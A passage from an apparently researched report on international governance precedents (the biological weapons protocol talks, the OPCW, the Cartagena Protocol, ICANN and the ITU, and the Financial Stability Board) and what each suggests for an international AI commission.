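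On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the text. International Information Programs' *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would Not Achieve its Objectives* (2001) contains his full statement. Mahley mainly argued that the approach used to inspect chemical facilities does not work for biology. Only a limited number of factories make the ingredients of chemical weapons, and their equipment is recognisable. But almost any sizeable biological facility could do weapons work, and the United States alone had thousands of them, perhaps tens of thousands. Governments could declare only an almost random selection of these facilities, and inspectors could visit only a random part of that selection.

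Suppose, for illustration, that a country has 10,000 suitable sites and declares 200 of them, and that inspectors visit ten of the declared sites each year. A weapons programme at a site chosen at random from the 10,000 would have a 0.1% chance of a routine visit in any year, and no chance of one if the government put it at an undeclared site.

Mahley also expected most visits to be in countries with large biotechnology industries, which were the least likely to cheat. Those visits could expose trade secrets and details of American defences against biological attack.

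The sampling argument is strong against routine visits but weaker against investigations on request, which could go to a suspect site even if its government had not declared it. Mahley's partial reply was that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not give accurate or complete information. Most of the other negotiators were willing to accept imperfect information. Pearson, Dando and Sims report in *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol* that statements on behalf of more than 50 of the roughly 55 states in the talks had just supported Tóth's text as the basis for a decision that year.

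*United States Rejects Protocol* (Rissanen, 2001) reports that the United States rejected both the draft and any further work on such an agreement. Because the group worked by consensus, its refusal ended the talks. CBW Events, a service that reports from the treaty's meetings in Geneva, argues that without the consensus rule the other countries could have carried on, as several delegates wanted. Their protocol would then not have covered the United States, which had the largest declared biodefence programme.

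Ward thinks the talks would have failed anyway. Russia wanted the protocol to define permitted quantities of each germ, which would have let a weapons programme hide by keeping within the limits. Iran, India, Pakistan and China wanted to restrict the right of exporting countries to refuse sales of biological equipment. Developing countries also proposed cutting the number of random visits whenever requests for technical assistance exceeded the planned number. Ward infers some of these governments' motives from their proposals, and the broad support for Tóth's text counts against his prediction. But it is easier to speak in favour of a draft than to ratify it, and members still disagree about export controls 25 years later.

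A few weeks after the United States rejected the protocol, letters containing anthrax killed five people there. The FBI later concluded that the sender worked at an American army biodefence laboratory. The attack did not revive the protocol, which is further evidence against Manning's idea that governments agree after a catastrophe.

### Yearly declarations and a staff of four

The BWC has yearly declarations instead of inspections. Members agreed in 1986 to report on matters such as their high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease, and in 1991 they added biodefence programmes and vaccine factories. In 2024 a record 113 members, about 60%, sent in reports. Another 108 reports had arrived by 12 September 2025, according to a background paper on the treaty by the BWC Implementation Support Unit (2025). The unit, which collects the reports and runs the meetings, dates only from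 2006. In 2022 members agreed to increase its staff from three to four.

The unit's chief said in a briefing, transcribed in the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025), that 35 members had never filed a report, down from 62 in 2020. Training by the unit probably helped. But about two-thirds of the reports filed in 2025 were open only to other governments. Of about 60 national officials who answered a survey, only 7% regularly looked at other countries' reports, and 59% rarely or never did.

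More declarations would not necessarily mean more compliance with the ban. The chief reminded members that the declarations were never designed to assess compliance. The Soviet Union filed them in the late 1980s while its Biopreparat organisation was secretly developing biological weapons.

Since 2023 a working group has been trying to strengthen the treaty, including through measures on verification. By the end of its August 2026 session, members had provisionally agreed on 93.5% of its draft report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). No part counts until every member accepts the whole, so the figure overstates how close the group is to success. The final session is due on 7–11 December 2026.

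Iran and Russia have raised objections at recent sessions. In August the United States questioned wording about "legally-binding" verification and opposed letting non-member donors, such as the EU, pay into a cooperation fund. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that governments also remain deeply divided over transfer controls. Some want easier access to biological technology, while others insist on their right to refuse exports.

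If the members agree, the treaty will gain one mechanism for scientific advice and another for international cooperation. The draft would also set up a further working group to continue discussing verification. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the conference that created the present group, warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

The need for consensus can also block much smaller decisions. The BWC Meeting of States Parties (2025) reported that it could not adopt its programme of work. According to CBW Events, the meeting dealt only with procedure, and none of the dozen or so delegations that spoke explicitly supported Russia's position.

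The effect of the ban is hard to judge. CBW Events points out that biological weapons never became as widespread as many had feared, and gives the treaty much of the credit. The treaty made such weapons illegitimate, and governments that had them hid the fact. But armies also had practical reasons to avoid weapons that spread unpredictably. The United States had renounced its own in 1969, before the treaty existed, so its compliance is weak evidence that the treaty had an effect. The Soviet Union expanded its programme after signing.

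### Why chemical weapons got inspectors

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which has about 500 staff, implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its routine inspections depend on three lists of chemicals and the quantity each factory handles. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make both ink and mustard gas. A government must declare any factory that makes, processes or uses more than one tonne of it a year, and above ten tonnes a year the factory is open to inspection.

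OPCW inspectors also checked the destruction of all the chemical weapons members had declared, about 72,000 tonnes. The United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023. The treaty was not the only cause, since the US Congress had ordered the destruction of most American stocks in 1985. But the treaty's inspections gave other countries proof that the weapons were gone, which the BWC has never provided.

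The OPCW has had less success with a determined violator. Syria joined in 2013, under threat of American air strikes after a nerve gas attack near Damascus, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Its forces later used chemical weapons again. In 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of a joint UN-OPCW investigation into who was responsible. OPCW members then voted, by 82 to 24, to let the organisation identify the attackers, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. The members of the BWC could not have taken either step over Russia's objection.

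The physical differences that Mahley described partly explain the contrast between the two treaties. A military stock of chemical weapons weighs many tonnes, and making its ingredients requires large, recognisable factories. A small sample of bacteria can be regrown into a large quantity, so an inspector would learn little from finding nothing missing from a freezer.

Timing mattered too. In 1968 Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons separately from chemical ones, because it thought they could be banned before governments agreed on inspections. Governments accepted a ban without inspections partly because they saw little military value in biological weapons. Negotiations on chemical weapons lasted until 1992. By then the Cold War was over and the Soviet Union had accepted foreign inspectors under a treaty on nuclear missiles. The chemical industry also helped design the inspections,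 whereas American drug companies opposed routine visits to their plants.

Inventors can work around lists of chemicals. The nerve agent used in Salisbury, England, in March 2018 was not on the OPCW's lists, and members did not agree to add chemicals of its type until November 2019.

The large data centres that train frontier AI models are much like chemical plants, while a copied model is more like a sample of bacteria. An AI commission could therefore borrow more from the OPCW for supervising training than for controlling models that have already spread.

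### The Cartagena Protocol and a shipment of seed

Governments adopted the Cartagena Protocol in 2000 to regulate international trade in living modified organisms, such as genetically modified (GM) seeds. It supplements the Convention on Biological Diversity, took effect in 2003 and has more than 170 members. Its main procedure, advance informed agreement, requires the importing country's consent before the first shipment of an organism intended for release into the environment.

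Suppose that a company in Norland wants to sell insect-resistant maize seed to farmers in Sudova, and that both countries are members:

1. On 1 March the company notifies Sudova's government and describes the maize, the inserted gene, the intended use and the results of a risk assessment.
2. Sudova must acknowledge the notice within 90 days, by 30 May. It can follow the protocol's procedure or its own national law, if that is consistent with the protocol.
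3. Under the protocol's procedure, Sudova has 270 days from the notice, until 26 November, to approve the seed, approve it with conditions, refuse it, ask for more information or extend the deadline. If it asks for a field trial result that takes the company 60 days to supply, those days do not count and the deadline moves to 25 January.
4. If Sudova approves the seed, later shipments of the same maize for the same use need no new agreement. If it refuses, Norland can ask it to reconsider in the light of new scientific evidence.

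If Sudova does not reply, that does not count as consent. It must base its decision on a risk assessment, which it can require the company to carry out or pay for. Under the precautionary principle, it may also refuse the seed when the science is uncertain.

The procedure does not cover maize sold as food or animal feed, although a farmer could plant some of the grain. Large grain exporters had insisted on this exception. A country that approves such a crop at home must tell the others through an online database, the Biosafety Clearing-House, and importers can apply their own laws.

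Several of the largest exporters of GM crops never joined the protocol. Canada and Argentina signed it but did not ratify it, and Australia did not sign. The United States cannot join because it has never ratified the parent convention. An AI treaty would have the same gap if the main developers' home countries stayed out, although importing countries could still apply their own rules at the border.

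The protocol produced a procedure, a database and, with international funding, draft biosafety laws in many developing countries. Its effect on trade is harder to identify, because a country can restrict GM seed under national law without the protocol. Access to large markets may have influenced farmers more than the protocol did. Manning argues that African countries limited GM crops because they feared losing sales to the EU, their main export market, which restricts such crops.

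### The WTO's biotech ruling

The EU approved no new GM products between June 1999 and August 2003. The United States, Canada and Argentina, large exporters that were not parties to the Cartagena Protocol, took the EU to the WTO. The EU argued that the WTO panel should take the protocol and the precautionary principle into account when interpreting trade law.

In September 2006 the panel ruled largely against the EU. It found that the EU had in practice imposed a general moratorium, which had unduly delayed its approval procedures. It also found that bans by six EU countries on products the EU had already approved lacked a proper risk assessment. The panel did not decide whether GM products were safe, or whether the EU was entitled to require approval before sale.

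The panel held that it had to take another treaty into account only if that treaty bound every WTO member. The three countries that brought the case were not bound by the protocol, so the panel set it aside. It accepted that it could consult a treaty that did not bind every member as a guide to the ordinary meaning of words, much like a dictionary, but found no need to do so. It also declined to rule on whether precaution had become a general principle of international law.

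A country that joins a new AI treaty could face the same problem. If it banned an untested model under the treaty's rules, an exporting country that had not joined could challenge the ban at the WTO. Under the 2006 panel's reasoning, a WTO panel could disregard the treaty if even one WTO member had not joined it. Later panels do not have to follow that reasoning, and critics object that almost no treaty would meet that condition. The founders of an AI commission could reduce the risk by basing its safety rules on published risk assessments, which trade law already recognises.

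The ruling changed European farming less than its outcome suggests. The EU had resumed approvals before the panel reported, and it did not appeal. It settled with Canada in 2009 and Argentina in 2010, and the United States suspended its request to retaliate. Since 2015 EU countries have been able to ban the growing of approved GM crops on grounds other than safety, and more than half of them promptly did so.

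### The WHO and the gene-edited babies

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited as embryos with CRISPR, a precise and fairly cheap gene-editing tool. Such changes can be inherited. In 2015 prominent scientists, including Berg, had urged colleagues not to attempt this. Researchers had observed the 1974 moratorium, but this time one small team went ahead despite the appeal. Manning described biotechnology as mainly self-regulated since Asilomar and warned that CRISPR had made it much easier to start such work.

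The World Health Organization (WHO) responded by setting up a committee of 18 experts to advise on standards for human genome editing. At its first meeting, in March 2019, the committee said it would be irresponsible for anyone to proceed with edited embryos in the clinic, and called for a registry of research. The WHO opened the registry later that year by adding genome editing to its existing database of clinical trials. In 2021 the committee published a governance framework and recommendations, including a way to report illegal or unethical research confidentially.

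The WHO cannot compel a researcher to register, and someone breaking the law has good reason not to. He Jiankui entered his trial in a Chinese registry only weeks before the announcement, long after the work began. A registry is more useful if funders, hospitals and journals refuse to deal with unregistered research, as the committee recommended.

The clearest sign that the committee had an effect came from Russia, where the biologist Denis Rebrikov announced plans in 2019 to implant edited embryos. The health ministry called such work premature and endorsed the WHO's position. The ministry might have refused permission anyway, but the WHO had given it an international position to cite.

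China acted through its own courts and laws. In December 2019 a court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for illegal medical practice. The government then amended the criminal code, which since March 2021 has made implanting edited embryos a crime in serious cases.

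## Internet governance: ICANN, the ITU and the UN summits

ICANN, a non-profit company in California, has coordinated the internet's registries of names and addresses since 1998 without a treaty. It can do this partly because website owners need to be in the registries for other people's computers to find their sites. Scientists, by contrast, can ignore the WHO's registry of gene-editing trials and carry on with their experiments. Governments have argued for most of the time since 1998 about whether a private company should coordinate the internet's registries. Some would prefer to give more of the work to the ITU, the UN telecommunications agency that Manning took as a model for setting AI standards.

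### Names, numbers and protocols

Computers on the internet have to use the same protocols, the rules for packaging and delivering data. Each network also needs numerical addresses that nobody else is using, or data would go to the wrong place. And people need names, such as example.org, that lead to the same site wherever they type them.

The domain name system turns names into addresses. Suppose someone types example.org. A computer at their internet provider, called a resolver, queries a "root" server to find which machines keep the records for .org. It queries one of those to find which machines keep the records for example.org, then gets the site's address from one of them. The root is a list of roughly 1,400 endings, such as .com, .org and .de, and every other name depends on it.

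The Internet Architecture Board, a committee of engineers, explained in *IAB Technical Comment on the Unique DNS Root* (2000) why the public internet can have only one root. With two, users of different providers could click on the same link and arrive at different sites. A resolver accepts the first matching answer it receives and cannot detect that another root would have given a different one. A private network can use its own names, but it still has to get the global names from the common root.

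No law requires internet providers to use that root. Each resolver's settings list the addresses of the root servers, and its operator can change that list. Several alternative roots were operating in 2000 without disrupting the internet, but few people used them, because a name that exists only in an alternative root does not work for most internet users.

A country that leaves the common root mainly harms itself. Suppose Norland has 50 million of the internet's roughly six billion users and switches to an incompatible root. Its people lose reliable access to the names that 5.95 billion others use, while everyone else loses contact with less than 1% of users. Norland could avoid most of this loss by copying the common root and adding a few names of its own, but outsiders could not reach those names, and the copy would go out of date unless Norland kept following ICANN's changes.

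### How ICANN works without a treaty

ICANN signs contracts with the companies that run registries for endings such as .com, and it accredits the registrars that sell names to the public. These companies pay fees and agree to follow ICANN's policies, and they can lose their business if they do not. The registrars write the same obligations into their customers' terms. A policy adopted in California therefore applies to a shopkeeper in Sudova who registers a name, without a vote in either country's legislature.

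The procedure for disputes over domain names is an example. Suppose a fraudster in Norland registers sudovagrid.com to imitate Sudova's grid operator. The operator complains to an approved arbitration body, such as the UN's intellectual property agency. It must show that the name is confusingly similar to its trademark, that the holder has no legitimate interest in the name, and that the holder registered and used it in bad faith. If the body's panel agrees, the registrar transfers the name after ten working days unless the holder goes to court. Neither government takes part. Manning's IAIC would have had to persuade a state to obey its rulings, but these rulings are carried out by a registrar, which could lose its accreditation if it refused.

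ICANN's contracts also give it a say in who runs a registry. In 2020 the Internet Society, a non-profit group that promotes an open internet, wanted to sell the organisation that runs .org to a private equity firm for more than $1 billion. The sale needed ICANN's consent, and ICANN refused two weeks after California's attorney general urged it to reject the sale. This shows that a body without a treaty still answers to officials in the place where it is based.

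Working groups of registries, registrars, businesses and non-commercial users draft most of ICANN's policies on domain names, and its board adopts them. Governments have no veto, but they sit on an advisory committee, and the board needs a 60% majority to reject advice on which they all agree.

Other private groups do much of the remaining work. Five regional registries receive blocks of addresses from ICANN and distribute them to network operators. Engineers in the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which anyone can join for free, write most of the protocols. The IETF decides by consensus and publishes its standards for anyone to use, and companies adopt them voluntarily.

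Manning wrote that ICANN has global regulatory authority although no treaty defines its jurisdiction, and thought that its minimal, ad hoc governance might suit outer space. This overstates ICANN's authority over country endings such as .de and .ru, because many of the organisations that run them cooperate with ICANN under loose agreements or none. ICANN has also been careful with its power. In 2022 it refused Ukraine's request to remove Russia's endings from the root, saying that it had to stay neutral. If it had agreed, other governments would have had a strong reason to prepare their own roots.

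### The World Summit and the Internet Governance Forum

For its first 18 years, ICANN managed the root under a contract with the US Department of Commerce, which had to approve every change to it. The US government used this power sparingly, but other governments disliked depending on American goodwill.

At the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN summit that met in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005, China, Brazil, Iran and others wanted an intergovernmental body to replace the United States in overseeing ICANN. The United States refused to give up this role, and shortly before the Tunis meeting the European Union moved partway towards the critics' position. Because ICANN was already running the domain name system, only the countries seeking change needed a new agreement.

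The governments settled on a compromise. They defined internet governance as the work of governments, companies and civil society "in their respective roles", without specifying those roles. They also promised "enhanced cooperation" on public policy, which some governments read as a step towards intergovernmental control and others as better cooperation among existing bodies. Two UN working groups later tried and failed to agree on what the phrase required.

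The third part was the Internet Governance Forum, an annual meeting open to governments, companies, engineers and campaigners. It can discuss any subject but makes no decisions, and the governments in Tunis specified that it would not oversee or replace existing organisations. It first met in Athens in 2006.

The Forum is a useful precedent for the voluntary forum on AI that Jelinek and colleagues expected to grow into a permanent committee. The Internet forum has held 20 annual meetings and inspired more than 170 national, regional and youth forums, but it has never gained the power to make decisions. Some participants would count this lack of power as a success, since governments and companies can speak freely when nobody has to vote on the result.

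### Radio, satellites and technical standards

European governments founded the ITU in 1865 so that telegrams could cross borders without clerks copying them out at each frontier. It has 194 member states. Companies and other groups can join its technical work, but only governments vote at its main conference.

The ITU's most important job is to prevent radio interference. If two neighbouring countries broadcast on the same frequency near their border, listeners in both hear noise, so each government gains from an agreement on who uses which frequency. Its members revise the Radio Regulations, a binding treaty, at a conference every three or four years.

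Satellites need similar coordination. Suppose Norland plans a communications satellite that will stay above a fixed point on the equator:

1. Norland sends the ITU the planned orbital position and frequencies, and the ITU publishes them.
2. Countries with earlier claims nearby can object if they expect interference, and Norland negotiates with them, perhaps by moving the satellite slightly or changing its frequencies.
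3. The ITU enters the result in an international register, and later applicants have to respect it.
4. Norland must begin using the position within seven years of its first filing or lose the claim.

The deadline discourages governments from reserving positions for satellites they never intend to launch. Members adapted it in 2019 for networks of many small satellites. An operator must launch 10% of its network within two years of the original deadline, half within five and all within seven. A company that claims 1,000 satellites therefore needs 100 in orbit after nine years, 500 after 12 and 1,000 after 14, or it must scale back its claim.

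The ITU also publishes technical standards, such as the system of international dialling codes, and helped develop the most widely used formats for compressing video. Countries and companies can ignore most of these standards, but equipment that does not follow them may not work with everyone else's.

This cooperation depends on governments wanting clear signals. In 2024 several European countries complained of interference with their satellites. The ITU's Radio Regulations Board traced it to ground stations in Russian-controlled territory and called on Russia to stop, but had no power to impose a penalty. The Radio Regulations work well for accidental interference, which benefits nobody, but much less well for deliberate jamming.

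### The Dubai conference of 2012

The ITU administers another treaty, the International Telecommunication Regulations. Its members met in Dubai in December 2012 to update the treaty, which governments had last revised in 1988, when international traffic was mainly telephone calls. ITU's *Conference concludes in Dubai* reports 151 participating states and 1,275 proposals. Pepper and Sharp, who worked for the network equipment maker Cisco, list mobile roaming, fraud, naming, addressing and the internet among the subjects debated.

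The final text dealt mostly with telecommunications, but the talks broke down over more general language. The conference adopted a non-binding resolution on the ITU's role in the growth of the internet, which angered Western delegations. The talks then stopped after a vote on countries' right to non-discriminatory access to networks, according to IP-Watch's *WCIT split after split vote on internet governance resolution* (2012).

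Of the 144 delegations entitled to sign, 89 did. The United States, the EU countries and Japan did not sign, nor did Kenya, Costa Rica and Colombia. Ten of the G20's 19 member countries signed, including China, Russia, Brazil and South Korea. India was among the nine that did not. At the previous conference, in 1988, 112 countries signed.

According to ITU's *The treaty signing process explained*, many of the 55 countries that did not sign said they wanted to consult their capitals first, so not all of them were opponents. The document puts the signatories' population at 3.8 billion, "over 60%" of the world. But the world had about seven billion people at the time, so the share was closer to 54%.

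The United States objected that the rules would encourage censorship, DW's *New telecom rules worry US* (2012) reports. The head of the ITU replied that the treaty would help poorer countries expand their online services and give more countries a voice, according to The Hindu. Governments that already censored the internet did not need the treaty to do so. The treaty also gave the ITU no control over domain names, so critics worried mainly about what later conferences might build on it.

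Members of the IAEA's Board accept majority decisions when they join, but countries outvoted at a conference like the one in Dubai can decline to sign the new treaty. They then remain bound by the 1988 treaty, which also governs their dealings with countries that joined the new one.

Three expert groups have since tried to resolve the split. ITU's *Final Report of the Expert Group on ITRs* (2026) records no agreement on whether having two treaties is a problem or what to do next. Members proposed suspending the talks (with or without a plan to resume them), appointing another expert group, or holding a new conference. A group of countries including Russia wants the conference and argues that states with no interest in improving the treaty should not block those that want to improve it.

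Members disagreed even on whether anyone uses the treaty. Some surveyed telecom operators in their region and found none that did, while others found operators whose contracts refer to it. Each side had reason to want the result it found. Most international traffic now moves under commercial contracts. Internet use worldwide rose from just over 15% of people in 2005 to 74% in 2025, and years of disagreement over the treaty did not visibly slow that growth.

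The ITU's main conference in Doha in November 2026 took up the question again. CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance* describes an African proposal to change how members review the regulations. According to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*, the ITU announced agreement on several other priorities, including AI standards, but did not say how members had settled this dispute.

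Members can nevertheless agree on who should lead the organisation. In 2022 an American, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, defeated a Russian candidate in a contest that many saw as a choice about the internet's future. In Doha she ran unopposed and received 164 of 173 votes, according to Telecompaper's *ITU member states return Bogdan-Martin for second term unopposed*.

The Internet Society's *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026) lists other proposals that the society expected or opposed. They would give the ITU more control over routing and addressing, a larger role in cybersecurity, or a mandate for rules that make online services pay network operators for carrying their traffic. The Internet Society has a stake in the outcome because it is the IETF's parent organisation and owns the organisation that runs .org under a contract with ICANN. Its warning that such changes could fragment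 the internet is plausible for addressing, where two authorities could issue the same number, but weaker for cybersecurity, where several organisations can help the same country without conflict.

### The end of American oversight

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor, revealed that American intelligence agencies were collecting communications around the world on a huge scale. This made it harder for the American government to claim that it could be trusted to oversee the internet, even though the agencies did not need control of the root to collect the communications. In March 2014 the government offered to give up its role, on condition that no government or intergovernmental organisation replaced it.

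ICANN's stakeholder groups spent two years designing the new arrangement. They gained the power to reject ICANN's budget and remove its directors, which was meant to replace the American government as a check on the board. Four US states sued to stop the handover, but a judge refused to block it, and the contract expired on 1 October 2016. Users noticed no change, because the same staff kept updating the list as before.

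The handover ended the US government oversight that had been the main complaint in 2005, but ICANN is still subject to American courts and sanctions law, and an American company, Verisign, still maintains the root under contract. Governments that wanted control by states also got less than they had asked for, because the US government passed its authority to a private community in which they only advise.

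### The UN review of December 2025

The Forum had no permanent place at the UN until the twenty-year review of the World Summit. In Tunis, governments had given it a five-year mandate, which they later extended twice, the second time to 2025. It relied on donations and could not plan far ahead.

The UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), adopted on 17 December, made the Forum permanent. A secretariat in the UN's economic and social department will continue to run it. Governments called for "appropriate staffing and resources" and invited the Secretary-General to propose how to fund it, but did not name a sum.

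They also kept the old ambiguities. The text repeats the Tunis definition of internet governance, including the phrase about respective roles, and reaffirms "enhanced cooperation" without explaining it. Nobody asked for a vote, though India thought the text was not ambitious enough, according to CircleID's *WSIS+20 a small light of hope in a darkening political landscape*. The next review is due in 2035.

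The hardest negotiations concerned a proposal to give governments a separate segment of the Forum. According to Global Partners Digital (2025), developing countries complained that governments and companies in richer countries increasingly made decisions affecting them, while the EU and others wanted to keep all groups on an equal footing. The negotiators settled on a dialogue among governments in which everyone else can take part. The developing countries have a fair point about access, because attending is expensive and the body of engineers that is open to everyone still meets mostly in English.

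### Content, surveillance, cybercrime and data flows

None of these bodies has settled what people may do or say online. ICANN's bylaws bar it from regulating content, which helps keep the system unified. China blocks many foreign websites, but its networks still use the common system of names and addresses. This lets it control what its citizens read and still trade with the rest of the world. It would have much more reason to leave if using the system required it to allow free speech.

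The exclusion is partial. Since April 2024, ICANN's contracts have required registries and registrars to act against domain names used for phishing or spreading malware. Manning had written in 2020 that ICANN had no capacity to deal with malicious uses of the internet. Almost every government and company opposes these abuses, and the contracts leave fraud and propaganda on websites to national authorities.

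Governments have discussed surveillance mainly in general terms. In the 2025 review they expressed concern about it and called on one another to respect human rights law, but they created no body to monitor compliance. A separate UN working group on how states should behave in cyberspace adopted a consensus report in July 2025 covering threats, norms and confidence-building measures, according to CADE's *OEWG 2021-2025 adopts its Final Report* (2025). The norms are voluntary, and states that agree to them still hack one another.

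Cybercrime is the area of internet governance that has moved furthest towards binding law, through two treaties made outside ICANN, the ITU and the Forum. A European convention of 2001 requires its members to outlaw offences such as hacking and to help one another investigate. The UN adopted a broader treaty in December 2024, and more than 60 states signed it when it opened for signature in October 2025. Human rights groups fear that governments will use the UN treaty's powers to gather evidence against critics.

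The largest markets have developed separate rules on data. The Carnegie Endowment calls the American approach to the internet market-driven, the European one rights-driven and the Chinese one state-driven, and treats cyberspace as a cautionary tale for AI. Global data flows grew 45-fold between 2005 and 2014, according to an estimate Manning cites, but there was no worldwide agreement on privacy or on where companies could store data. He hoped WTO talks would produce one, but the text that many members agreed in 2024 left out rules on the free flow of data, and the United States did not support it. The EU's privacy law has had more influence abroad, because foreign companies that want European customers have to obey it.

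### Which part of the internet AI resembles

On the hopeful reading, much of AI needs the same kind of coordination as internet names and protocols. AI agents that book travel or buy supplies have to exchange messages with other companies' software, and developers gain when they all use the same format. Companies have already begun to coordinate without governments. Anthropic published a standard way to connect models to other software in 2024, its rivals OpenAI and Google adopted it, and a foundation supported by several companies took it over in December 2025. Governments have also readily endorsed technical coordination. *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) reports that ITU members in Doha agreed to promote "the secure and interoperable use of AI technologies" and to support international standards.

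The pessimistic reading is that countries have less reason to join AI rules than to stay on the internet's common root. A network that leaves the root loses contact with most of the world, whereas *Learning from the past for designing AI global governance systems* (Jankovic 2020), a summary of a paper by Jacob Greenspon, concludes that countries that stay out of AI rules are generally no worse off than those that join. Internet governance has also made the least progress on surveillance, disinformation and cyberattacks, which are among the main worries about AI.

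AI is already part of disputes over internet governance. Some members of the ITU's expert group cited AI as a reason to revise the telecommunications treaty, and others replied that a treaty is too inflexible for new technology. One participant, Hill, proposed that the treaty stop AI systems from having full autonomous control of critical telecommunications networks. After the ITU's 2024 standards assembly, the DNS Research Federation warned that the agency's move into emerging technologies could duplicate work under way elsewhere.

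The hopeful reading holds for formats and connections, but not for most safety rules. A technical body might still take on a few safety rules alongside its main work, as ICANN did when it added provisions on phishing and malware to its contracts. Suppose AI agents needed an entry in a shared register before banks and shops would deal with them. The register's operator could require each developer to name a responsible person and report serious accidents, and most developers would accept this to stay listed. If the operator also required a six-month safety test, developers would have a strong reason to start a rival register, and banks and shops could accept entries from both. Rival registers would not work this way for domain names, because a resolver has no way to determine which of two conflicting roots is correct.

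## The Financial Stability Board, a standing body the G20 did create

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) is the one standing body the G20 has created that shapes the rules of a global industry. It coordinates the central banks, finance ministries and regulators that oversee banks and financial markets. It is the closest precedent for a G20 AI commission because it has worked by consensus since 2009, without a treaty or the power to bind its members.

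### From a G7 forum to a G20 board

The Board grew out of a smaller body, the Financial Stability Forum. After the Asian financial crisis, G7 finance ministers asked Hans Tietmeyer, the head of Germany's central bank, how national supervisors could work together better. He recommended creating the Forum, which first met in Washington in April 1999. According to the Board's own history, the Forum brought together finance ministries, central banks and supervisors from the main financial centres with the international committees that write financial standards.

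In November 2008, two months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, G20 leaders called on the Forum to admit more countries. In April 2009 they re-established it as the Board, with a broader mandate, and in September they endorsed its charter. The process took ten months, less time than most treaties take to draft, but the leaders were enlarging a body that already had members, working methods and a host.

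The Board's role grew after it began work. Under the FSB's original charter, members promised to implement international financial standards and undergo peer reviews. A revised charter in 2012 added a promise to take part in monitoring of their agreed commitments. The Board had no legal identity until January 2013, when it registered as an association under Swiss law.

### A charter without legal force

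The *Charter of the Financial Stability Board* (2012) states that it is "not intended to create any legal rights or obligations", so members can ignore a recommendation they have approved without breaking any law. They decide by consensus in a plenary, where countries with larger economies and financial markets have more seats. Members send central bank governors, heads of regulatory agencies and deputy finance ministers, or their immediate deputies. Private firms have no seats, though the chair can invite them to particular sessions.

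The Board has 70 member institutions from 25 jurisdictions, along with international organisations and standard-setting committees. The jurisdictions are the G20's 19 member countries, the EU, Hong Kong, the Netherlands, Singapore, Spain and Switzerland. Six regional groups bring in about 70 more jurisdictions. Russia is still a member, but its authorities have agreed to stay away from meetings for now.

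The FSB does all this with about 38 staff and 15.2 million Swiss francs a year, according to the accounts it published in September (FSB, 2026). The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, pays 98% of the cost, provides free offices in Basel and employs nearly all the staff. The Board itself owns nothing, and its arrangement with the BIS runs to January 2028, renewing automatically unless one side gives a year's notice.

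Neither Manning's commission nor the Coordinating Committee of Jelinek and colleagues had a source of money. The Board's example suggests that the new body's budget could be small if it left inspection and enforcement to national agencies. But it would need a host like the BIS, which has its own income and so does not need contributions from parliaments, and no such institution exists for AI.

### Derivatives reform from mandate to progress table

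The Board usually starts work on a reform at the G20's request. Specialist committees, such as the Basel Committee for banks, then write the detailed standards, and each country puts them into its own law. The Board and the committees use progress tables and peer reviews to track which countries have done so, and report to the G20.

The reform of derivatives shows how long this takes. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. Before the crisis, banks agreed most of these contracts privately, "over the counter", and regulators could not see who owed what to whom. Suppose bank A owes bank B $50 million, B owes C $50 million and C owes A $50 million. If C fails, A may be unable to pay B, although the three debts cancel out. A central counterparty prevents this by standing between the banks. Each bank then owes the counterparty $50 million and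 is owed the same amount, so every balance is zero. The counterparty also collects deposits to cover losses, but it becomes a danger itself if it fails.

At Pittsburgh in September 2009, G20 leaders agreed that banks should report all such contracts to central databases. By the end of 2012, standardised contracts were also to go through central counterparties and, where appropriate, trade on exchanges or electronic platforms. Contracts not centrally cleared would require more capital, and in 2011 the leaders added minimum deposits, called margin, for them. Specialist committees wrote the standards, and the Board began publishing progress reports, which for many years appeared twice a year.

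Most countries missed at least some of the deadlines. In mid-2017, ten of the Board's 24 jurisdictions still lacked margin rules that met the agreed schedule, according to Mondo Visione's *FSB Reports on Reforms to OTC Derivatives Markets* (2017). A year later, 21 had full reporting rules. A&O Shearman's *Financial Stability Board Publishes Report on Progress of Over-The-Counter Derivatives Market Reforms* lists the other three as Argentina, South Africa and Turkey.

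By 2022, ten years after the main deadline, all but one of the 24 jurisdictions had reporting rules. Seventeen required central clearing and 13 required platform trading, according to the FSB's *OTC Derivatives Market Reforms* (2022). Eighteen had the final capital rules, up from 15 a year earlier, according to Markets Media's *FSB Reports on OTC Derivatives Market Reforms* (2022). These totals slightly overstate progress because the FSB counts the EU as five jurisdictions, one for each member state with its own seat. If the EU is counted once, 13 of 20 required central clearing.

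Counting countries also understates the reform's reach, because the ones without rules have small markets. The FSB's *G20 Implementation Monitoring Review* (2025), an interim report, finds that the places where the vast majority of global trading happens have adopted the whole package. It also finds that legal barriers still stop regulators from sharing much of the data they collect, even though sharing was one reason for collecting it.

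It is uncertain how much of this would have happened without the Board. The United States passed its own derivatives law in July 2010, before the Board's first progress report, and the EU followed in 2012. Both had suffered in the crisis and had reasons to act alone. The Board probably did more to keep their rules compatible and to get countries with smaller markets to adopt reforms than to persuade the United States and the EU, the two largest markets, to act.

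### Slower adoption of bank capital and crypto rules

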